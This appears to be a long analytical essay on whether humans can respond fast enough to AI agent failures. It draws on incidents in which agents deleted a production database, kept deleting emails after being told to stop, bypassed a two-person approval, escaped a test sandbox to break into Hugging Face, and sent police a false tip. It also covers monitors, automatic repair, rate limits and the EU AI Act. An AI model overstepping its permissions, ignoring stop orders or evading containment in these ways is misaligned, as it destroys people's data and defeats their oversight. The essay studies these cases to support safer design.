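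The agent used an access key meant for managing web domains. Wang and colleagues note that the key also allowed it to delete live data. The hosting company, Railway, did not ask for confirmation. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is plausible, but a model's account of its own behaviour may not accurately describe what caused it.

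Most drivers take less than nine seconds to grab the wheel, but they know what the warning means. Someone watching the agent would have had to spot the command, realise that the volume held live data and decide to step in. The deletion was a single command to Railway, so shutting down the agent after it had sent the command would probably have changed nothing. It may already have been too late to prevent the deletion when the nine seconds began.

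Crane responded quickly by ordinary standards. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a minor website's retelling of Crane's post, reports that Crane publicly appealed to Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. Ten minutes is more than 60 times as long as the deletion took.

PocketOS had time to prevent the loss before the agent started work, by using a key with fewer permissions or keeping a recent backup elsewhere. Knight Capital had a similar chance in the days after its faulty installation.

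The only other backup was three months old. Crane spent hours with customers, rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, though an AI system wrote that summary.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports, however, that Railway recovered the data within days. PocketOS could not reverse the deletion alone, and its customers had already had to manage without their records. Railway also extended a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. With such a delay, a response within 10 minutes, which was far too late in this case, would have come long before the data was deleted.

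### A stop command that did not work

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, which includes work on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an agent that takes instructions by instant message, on her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it started deleting emails without asking.

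According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during *context compaction*. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the software replaces older parts with a shorter version. Her main inbox was larger than the test inbox and presumably filled the available space sooner. If so, weeks of testing on the small inbox could not have revealed the problem.

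She saw what was happening and ordered the agent to stop, but it carried on. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her increasingly desperate messages. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and she had to run to her computer to stop it. TechBriefly and Wang and colleagues report that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's headline describes only an attempt to delete them.

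Yue noticed the fault, understood it and decided what to do while emails were still disappearing. Her response latency was long because her first action had no effect. The tanker crew who sprayed water on burning oil had likewise responded without stopping the damage. Yue was close enough to run to the machine, but if she had been on a train, being just as alert would not have helped.

Her order to stop reached the agent through the same channel as all her other instructions. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent treats a ban typed into a prompt as one request to weigh against others, rather than as a limit it cannot cross. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database although the user had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

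People who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, through a second device, an administrator or the power supply. When a German man's Alexa began playing loud music at 2 a.m. while he was out, he could not stop it from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged it.

Formal approval steps can fail as well. Amazon required two people to sign off changes to its live cloud systems. In December 2025 its agent Kiro was working on a bug and had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass that requirement. It then deleted and rebuilt part of a system, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

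### Three weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In mid-2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. During these tests, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
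| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service fails, staff discover that it has been compromised, take it offline and begin repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
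| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert comes at 12:03 UTC, and staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, tells Hugging Face and carries out its first containment measures |

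The harm to Hugging Face began early on 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests about eight and a half days later. The time margin was therefore about minus eight and a half days, whichever event counts as the start of the fault, because moving the start changes the time to harm and the response latency equally. Counting from the June alert, the time to harm was about 14 days and the response latency more than 22. Counting from 8 July, they were about 3 days and nearly 12. The choice of start does change how long people had to act before the harm began.

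OpenAI's staff noticed a warning sign in time and traced it to the right test, but they made mistakes in interpreting it and deciding what to do. The report acknowledges that, when the tests restarted, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' behaviour was, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The June decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The models were supposed to be attacking things, so a security alert from that test could well have seemed normal. But OpenAI could switch off the test, which gave it a safe state that the Boeing pilots and the grid operators did not have. A needless pause would have delayed research somewhat, which seems minor compared with a break-in at another company.

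Hugging Face worked out that it was under attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI system that separates real security signals from everyday noise. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, and estimates that this took hours instead of days. Safety filters on commercial models had blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran a freely available model on its own machines.

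The attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

OpenAI has also changed its rules. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behaviour. If the teams it calls cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. In June, responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would be expected to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false.

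OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate knowing what to look for. An earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it, and the June alert had already given OpenAI two weeks' warning. The rule about pausing will probably help more than earlier alerts, if staff follow it even when pausing is inconvenient.

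### A false tip that took 81 days to report

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them.

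CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered what its model had done, which took more than two months, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam and the website never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's oversight had nothing to do with that. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted days of work on a murder case long before Anthropic's message arrived.

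A single false form is hard for the sender to detect because nothing breaks, losses don't accumulate, and any damage happens elsewhere. To catch it early, the company would have had to check what its model was submitting to real websites, or it could have prevented it by blocking all submissions. The police had no reason to suspect an AI company.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

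The people in these cases were short of time, lacked a working control or misjudged what they saw. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the design of agents also weakens the people who are supposed to oversee them. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face.

One argument extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents. A user has to get a job done and also judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for approval. Users get tired and start to approve without looking, and their own skills fade from lack of use.

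Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI companies can use people's approvals to train their models, a step Bainbridge did not have to consider. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents whose plans are easier to approve and harder to check. Users would then become worse overseers, partly because the agents had adapted to inattentive users.

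The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Decades of research, including Mackworth's clock test, show that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines. Mitchell and colleagues cite direct evidence about agents from a study in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Other studies found that chatbot users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Some developers have complained publicly that approving an agent's work is mind-numbing.

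This is good evidence that overseers take shortcuts, but weaker evidence that overseeing agents makes the same person worse at it over time. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and have not shown that it happens. They cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system, but they call this initial evidence, and writing an essay is not much like supervising an agent.

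A more direct test would be to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the same people caught over several months. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors as a routine check on overseers, who could take a break or retrain if they missed too many. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often. Either measure would show whether a response time measured in someone's first week still held in their sixth month. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

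One of Wang and colleagues' incidents is an example of attention fading with use. A Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly for months before a fatal crash in 2016. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that last trip, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code are less clear evidence that attention fades, because experienced users also interrupted more often.

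Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects on people. These points suggest that people will adapt slowly, but do not rule out adaptation. Players of the beer game improved with practice, but someone who wrongly approves an agent's action may never learn of the mistake.

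Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because somebody still has to read them and a tired reader may trust a wrong explanation. They therefore also want employers to enforce breaks, share long watches between several people and have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. Mackworth's half-hour rests offer some support for the first two. Some people would dislike these measures, since early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

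Overseers' fatigue or loss of skill does not explain the worst delays described above. A rested expert could hardly have stopped the PocketOS deletion, and Yue was watching closely enough to notice what her agent was doing as it happened. OpenAI's responders investigated the June alert before advising against a stop. Mitchell and colleagues' argument probably applies better to the errors that nobody noticed, which are the largest group in the table of incidents.

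*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long run of work. It recommends a common alternative, in which people make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is, and approve fewer actions once an agent has proved reliable. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but if Mitchell and colleagues are right, overseers get out of practice during the months an agent takes to prove itself. A good record in one setting also may not carry over to another, as Yue found when she moved her agent from the test inbox to the real one.

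## What can act when people are too slow?

Even a highly trained person could not have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Engineers can often shorten the response latency by having a machine respond instead of a person, or lengthen the time to harm by slowing the fault down or making its effects reversible. But machines sometimes act when they shouldn't, slowing a system also delays its useful work, and keeping actions reversible takes extra storage and effort.

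### The fighter jet that pulls itself up

Three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, according to Air Force Magazine. Many of these pilots have lost track of which way is up or passed out in a hard turn. Engineers gave the F-16 six warning systems, but the accident rate per flying hour did not change. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and the systems often warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

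The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in late 2014, takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It carries a digital map of the terrain and constantly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the system acts the instant this path touches the ground. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear, then returns control to the pilot.

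Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give the three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid a collision. This order makes sense because pilots can turn off a system that gets in their way, and it then can't prevent collisions.

Researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up at their own limit, to find out when they would consider a recovery too early. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant. They rarely wanted to leave less than about 1.5 seconds before the point of no return, the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. Auto GCAS waits until 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up at least 0.7 seconds earlier, so a pilot who is still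 diving probably needs help.

Air Force test teams reached a similar figure for their own flights. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, report that the teams treat a margin of more than 8 seconds as routine and less than 2.5 seconds as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a well-tested automatic recovery system. LeClair and colleagues, who studied how to bring Auto GCAS to small civilian aircraft, suggest that it could activate with 4 to 10 seconds left if the pilot is disoriented, since civilian pilots rarely need to fly as close to the ground.

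Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both pages are undated, but Lockheed Martin's refers to 2020 as the future, so the total is probably higher now. One of the pilots was a student who passed out during training. Air Combat Command reports that he was less than four seconds from death and that his instructor knew he could not wake up in time. He almost certainly would have crashed without the system, though nobody can prove that about every pilot counted.

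The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design target based on past accidents, so it is not a measured success rate.

LeClair and colleagues expect some unnecessary activations in military aircraft because of technological limits and the demands of combat missions. For small civilian aircraft, they propose a goal of one per 1,000 flying hours when the aircraft cruises at least 1,000 feet above mountainous ground. They would accept up to one per 10 hours for aircraft that stay much closer to the ground.

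Auto GCAS may also change how pilots fly. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. Doing so would offset some of the safety that the system adds. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, but that the arrows could change how they flew.

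### Telling the pilot what to do

Airliners carry the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. Like Auto GCAS, it measures danger in time. UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, guidance from the British aviation regulator, explains that the alerts depend on the time until the two aircraft are closest rather than the distance between them.

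TCAS gives its instruction 15 to 35 seconds before that moment and is designed for the pilot to respond within 5 seconds. With 15 seconds' warning, a 5-second response leaves the aircraft 10 seconds to move out of the way. A pilot who took 12 seconds, about as long as the Ethiopian Airlines captain took to make his first correction, would leave 3 seconds.

UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* tells pilots to obey the aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS) immediately, even if air traffic control has told them to do something else, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. This rule removes most of the time pilots would spend understanding the situation and deciding what to do. But SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from a European air traffic research programme, says that pilots often don't respond exactly as TCAS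 expects. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) reports that pilots' failure to follow TCAS instructions is among Europe's top five operational safety hazards.

The SESAR report proposes connecting TCAS to the autopilot, which Airbus has already done on some aircraft. The pilots would then be on the loop, watching a manoeuvre that they could override. Instructing the pilots instead of acting automatically makes more sense when there are 15 seconds to act than when there is less than one, because the pilots may have information that the system lacks. However, the assumption that they will respond within five seconds only holds if they are used to following instructions before questioning them.

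### Limiting how far a fault can spread

If nobody can make the response fast enough, engineers can sometimes slow the harm instead. In a *staged release*, a company gives a new program to a few users first and waits before giving it to more. Suppose a company with a million customers sends an update to 1 percent of them, waits a day, and then sends it to everyone else. If the staff discover a serious fault within that day, it has reached 10,000 customers instead of a million.

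In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed about 8.5 million of them by then. Withdrawing it did not restart those machines, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages.

Each stage has to last long enough for people to notice a problem, and the early users have to resemble the later ones. Summer Yue's weeks of testing on a small inbox were a kind of staged release, but the fault appeared only in the large one. Knight Capital also installed its trading code in stages, but this revealed nothing because the code didn't handle live orders until the last day. Waiting can also cause harm, because if the update fixes a security flaw, customers in the last stage stay exposed the longest.

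A *rate limit* restricts how much a system can do in a given time, and a spending limit does the same for money. The largest possible loss is then easy to calculate:

largest loss = limit per hour × response latency in hours

Suppose an agent buys advertising overnight and nobody checks its work for up to 16 hours. With a spending limit of $50 an hour, it can waste at most $800. A company that could afford to lose only $400 would have to halve the limit or check twice as often. Setting the limit this way requires an estimate of the longest time people might take to check, rather than the usual time.

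Rate limits also stop legitimate work on busy days, and they restrict only the quantity they count. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have saved most of Yue's 200 emails, but it would have allowed the single command that deleted PocketOS's database.

### Making a nine-second deletion repairable

When harm happens in one step, people need a way to stop that step before it takes effect or reverse it afterwards. A *waiting period* delays the action, as when an outbox holds emails for ten minutes. *Recoverable deletion* removes data from use at once but keeps a copy for a fixed period before erasing it.

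In a hypothetical company, an agent starts to delete the customer database at 14:00:00 and finishes nine seconds later.

| Time | Event | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06 | Staff notice that the website has stopped working | 6 |
| 14:16 | They find out that the database is gone | 10 |
| 14:20 | They agree to restore it | 4 |
| 14:22 | They enter the command | 2 |
| 14:37 | The database is back | 15 |

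The response latency is 37 minutes. Without a recovery period, the time to harm is nine seconds and the time margin is about minus 37 minutes. If the system keeps the deleted data for an hour, it erases the data permanently at 15:00:09, so the margin is plus 23 minutes. The staff can now repair the damage, although neither they nor the agent work at a different speed. Customers still lose the service for 37 minutes.

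An hour may be too short, however. Suppose the median response takes 37 minutes and one response in 20 takes at least twice as long. If response times follow a lognormal distribution, about 13 percent of responses would still miss the one-hour deadline. Keeping the data for two hours would reduce this to about 0.3 percent.

Keeping deleted data for two hours would not help if the deletion happened at night and nobody noticed until morning. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, warns that people may take hours or days to notice an agent's mistake. Storage is usually cheap compared with a lost database, so keeping deleted data for several days is probably sensible for most business records.

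The agent must not be able to shorten the recovery period or erase the copy, or one mistaken command could still destroy the data permanently. Keeping deleted data also conflicts with privacy when a customer has asked a company to erase personal records. And recovery works only for things the company controls, such as its own database, and not for an email a stranger has already read.

### Asking people only about actions they cannot undo

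Some actions leave too little time to undo the harm, so a person has to approve them first. If the system holds only those actions for approval, most of its work is not delayed. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of agents' actions appear irreversible. At that rate, a system that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about 8 approvals, and a person can plausibly read 8 requests carefully in a day, but not all 1,000.

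The difficulty is deciding which actions to hold. An agent that mistakes real data for test data would also label the deletion harmless. The system that carries out the deletion should therefore apply the label, based on what the data is.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), whose authors include staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, also makes reversibility central. It proposes that automated monitors follow agents as they work, then stop them or call a person when something looks wrong. The amount of monitoring would depend on the stakes, how easily people could undo the agent's actions, and the agent's *affordances*, meaning what its tools, memory and planning abilities let it do.

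An agent that summarises documents would need little monitoring under this proposal, while one that transfers money would need a lot. Partnership on AI counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible and work in a test environment as reversible. Actions taken through another company's service can fall in between. PocketOS, for example, got its data back only because its hosting company could recover it.

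The proposal calls for checks before an action, during it and across several steps, since no single check catches everything. For high-stakes, irreversible actions, the check beforehand matters most because the others may come too late. Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, so it makes sense to concentrate it where failures would be worst. But the stakes are not always obvious in advance. For example, Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the police while doing example tasks on random web pages.

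Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that restrictions alone aren't enough because they depend on people predicting failures, whereas monitoring can catch failures people didn't predict. This is partly right. A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour can catch a new kind of fault, but someone still has to decide what counts as unusual.

### How fast can an AI agent repair its own mistakes?

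In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested a system that responds automatically to agents' mistakes. The system, Agent Incident Response, checks for trouble after each step in which the agent uses certain tools. For example, a rule might require a check, after the agent runs code, for any sensitive file it has copied into an unprotected folder. If the check finds one, the agent deletes the copy, confirms that no others remain and abandons its task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

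The researchers tested AIR on agents that write code, agents that handle objects in a simulated home, and agents that use a web browser. All of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. The average times, in seconds, were:

| Agent | Carrying out the task | Detecting the incident | Containing and repairing it | Writing a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Simulated home | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
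| Browser | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

Detection and repair together took about 17 to 38 seconds, far less than the 37 minutes in the database example. But AIR checks a step only after it is complete, so it cannot interrupt a nine-second deletion. In the tests, the code agent deleted sensitive files eight times, and AIR detected every deletion but could not reverse any of them.

Xiao and colleagues judged repair impossible or inapplicable for 18 of the 25 kinds of coding incident. In the other seven, AIR repaired all 122 incidents. Speed therefore mattered less than whether there was anything left to repair. If the deleted files had gone into recoverable storage for an hour, 17 seconds would have been more than enough to restore them.

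AIR checks the agent's plan against the new rules, so it can prevent a second deletion. This is useful for faults that recur, but it doesn't protect a company from losing its database the first time.

AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but that is a small sample. The agent also failed to finish 27 of the 35 browser tasks for other reasons, so AIR had less normal activity to flag by mistake. The checks made safe tasks 40 to 44 percent slower. To reduce this delay, Xiao and colleagues suggest running a small, fast model alongside the agent, with a short pause between steps.

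AIR's main set of rules was written by hand from the descriptions of the dangers in the tests, which probably made detection easier than it would be in normal use. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, AIR detected 85 to 96 percent of incidents. Some of those rules required the agent to restore a deleted file even though no copy existed.

### When the protection acts wrongly

Automatic protection can itself cause harm, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. Auto GCAS could in principle pull an F-16 up into another aircraft. The Air Force therefore developed a second system that chooses among nine manoeuvres to avoid other aircraft, and then had to decide which system should take priority when their commands conflicted.

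LeClair and colleagues measure the overall effect with a *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system ÷ risk of collision without it

Suppose a group of aircraft would have 100 crashes without a protection system. With the system, they have 10 crashes that it was never designed to prevent, 5 in which it activates but fails to prevent the crash, and 2 that it causes. The system therefore prevents 85 crashes and causes 2, and the risk ratio is 17/100, or 0.17.

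However, a ratio below 1 isn't enough to decide whether people should accept the system, because it may kill people who would have survived without it. LeClair and colleagues set a stricter limit for causing danger than for failing to prevent it. They would accept one failure to clear the ground per 1,000 flying hours, but only one error that creates a new collision risk per 10,000 hours near airports and per 100,000 hours in cruise.

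Those limits are hard to verify. The experimental system for small aircraft flew for 61 hours. To be 95 percent confident that an error happens less than once in 100,000 hours, engineers would need about 300,000 error-free hours. LeClair and colleagues recommend running many simulated flights with random variations, but a simulation can leave out conditions that its designers overlooked.

For AI agents, false alarms are a more everyday problem. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested monitors that need very little computation on 2,823 runs and found that they caught 71 percent of failures with false alarms limited to 5 percent. Suppose this limit means that 5 percent of healthy runs trigger an alarm, and that one run in 100 fails. In 10,000 runs, the monitors would catch 71 of the 100 failures and interrupt 495 healthy runs, so about seven out of eight alarms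 would be false. A company could reduce the interruptions by making the monitors less sensitive, but it would miss more failures.

Stopping an agent may not help even when the alarm is right. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* found that the main benefit of its test was to show when not to intervene. An interruption can confuse an agent that would have corrected its own mistake. It is therefore important to measure what happens after the alarm as well as how many failures the monitor catches.

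### Shared blind spots

A monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it watches. Suppose an agent mishandles 10 percent of dangerous requests, and a monitor misses 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, about 1 percent of dangerous requests get past both. But if half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that the monitor shares, at least 5 percent get past both.

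AIR has this weakness because the agent checks its own work. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or a separate checker. But an agent with a blind spot may be confident when it is wrong, and so not ask for help.

Auto GCAS avoids part of the problem because it doesn't depend on what the pilot believes about the aircraft's position. But an error in its map or navigation data could make it act needlessly or fail to act. LeClair and colleagues want the autopilot to limit the commands it accepts from Auto GCAS, so that a single Auto GCAS error can't move the controls to their limit. Spain's load shedding worked as designed in 2025, but the original problem was voltage, and the system measured only frequency.

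### Stopping is not always safe

Automatic protection is simplest when the system has a safe state, but an aircraft in flight doesn't have one. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can only put the aircraft into a wings-level climb and hand control back. This gives the pilot some time but doesn't restore consciousness if the pilot has passed out.

Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can also leave data inconsistent. Suppose an agent is moving customer accounts to a new database, and a monitor stops it halfway. Some customers may appear in both databases and others in neither. Engineers can avoid this by making the system apply either all the changes or none, or by saving earlier states that it can return to. They have to build in these safeguards before a fault occurs, because a monitor that can only stop the agent cannot restore the missing accounts.

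A safeguard that protects one part of a system may endanger the rest of the system. When Spanish power plants disconnected to protect their equipment from high voltage, they pushed the voltage higher for everyone else. A trading halt can also trap investors in positions they urgently want to sell.

### Who chooses the limits?

Automatic protection lets people make the judgement in advance. Engineers and test pilots decided years beforehand how close to the ground an F-16 can dive before it pulls up automatically. They could fly repeated tests, compare results and argue about them, which an operator can't do in an emergency.

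A mistaken limit can affect every machine that uses it, and it may go unnoticed until it causes a failure. LeClair and colleagues give the example of a system that does not act when the landing gear is down. This presumably prevents unwanted pull-ups during normal landings, but the system also cannot save a pilot who becomes disoriented with the gear down. They also say nobody has statistically validated the crash risks attached to the Air Force's time limits.

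People who set a limit also have to guess how others will react to it. The F-16's six warning systems failed partly because their designers misjudged how many early warnings pilots would tolerate. If an agent's spending limit stops useful work every afternoon, someone will probably raise it, perhaps without recalculating how much the agent could lose overnight.

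## Do rules that require human oversight allow for the time it takes?

Some safety rules set times, such as the 30 minutes in German nuclear standards or the five-minute halts on US stock exchanges. Laws that require people to oversee AI systems and weapons rarely set times. They mostly list what the overseer must be able to do.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for use in eight listed areas, such as education, recruitment and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

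Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. These abilities correspond to noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. Article 14 requires them only "as appropriate and proportionate" and sets no time for any of them.

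Suppose the imaginary waterworks used AI to control its dosing, and the system counted as high-risk. On both shifts, a trained operator has an alarm, a screen and a command that closes the valve, but the time margin is 8 minutes by day and minus 5 at night. An inspector who checked only the listed abilities could approve both shifts. A stricter inspector could argue that nobody oversees the plant *effectively* at night. The stricter reading seems better, because otherwise "effectively" would add nothing to the list. However, the company would then have to guess how large a margin it needs.

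Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human approval in only one case. When an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, nobody may act on the match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The Act also places duties on *deployers*, the organisations that use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, in a version from May 2026, they must assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay".

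That deadline starts only when the deployer has reason to suspect a problem, so it doesn't cover the time before anyone notices. Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A duty to report promptly would not have shortened that delay, although a duty to monitor might have.

### A duty that has not started yet

Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. The rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated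 products.

The delay was partly because the technical standards meant to turn the Act's general duties into specific requirements were late. A standard on human oversight could still specify how to compare response time with time to harm. Without one, each provider will have to decide what effective oversight means for its product.

### Applying Article 14 to AI agents

Many AI agents will fall outside Article 14 even after it takes effect. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common types of agent to the EU laws that cover them. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that writes and installs software usually faces only transparency and cybersecurity rules. Article 14 would therefore probably not have applied to the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, and an agent can do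 fast, permanent damage in a use that the Act does not list as high-risk.

Nannini and colleagues suggest that providers of high-risk agents may need three kinds of oversight. People can review actions afterwards, watch and intervene as the agent works, or monitor the system continuously over its whole period of use. Review afterwards is not enough if an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An agent that can take such an action needs a way for people to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt before the action or an undo function where technically possible. Deployers should also be able to adjust how much the agent may do alone.

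Nannini and colleagues point out that Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Which actions need approval depends on the provider's own assessment of the remaining risk. They also want providers to document what would happen if an action were not carried out, including how urgent the action is. The assessment would then take time into account, though a provider could still underestimate how long its customers' staff take to respond.

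Companies may cut back on approvals if each one stops all the agent's work. An agent that needs 8 approvals a day, each taking half an hour, would be idle for 4 hours. Nannini and colleagues propose holding back only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. A recruitment agent could keep reading applications while a rejection email waits for a manager, but it could not mark that applicant as rejected. The agent's control software would recheck the held steps before continuing, since the situation may have changed. The agent would lose less time waiting, provided the software correctly identifies the dependent steps.

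Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are more doubtful in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that Article 14 assumes people can follow what an agent is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it. Agents may work too fast and in too many places for that, particularly when several interact. A kill switch that shuts an agent down after certain events works only if somebody has predicted those events. Rolling a system back to an earlier safe state may be impossible once the agent has sent a payment or an email.

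These objections apply more to some agents than to others. A person can press a stop button without having predicted the fault, but the button can still fail if the person responds too late or, as Summer Yue found, if the agent carries on anyway. Engineers can also make some irreversible actions reversible, as PocketOS's hosting company did by delaying more deletions.

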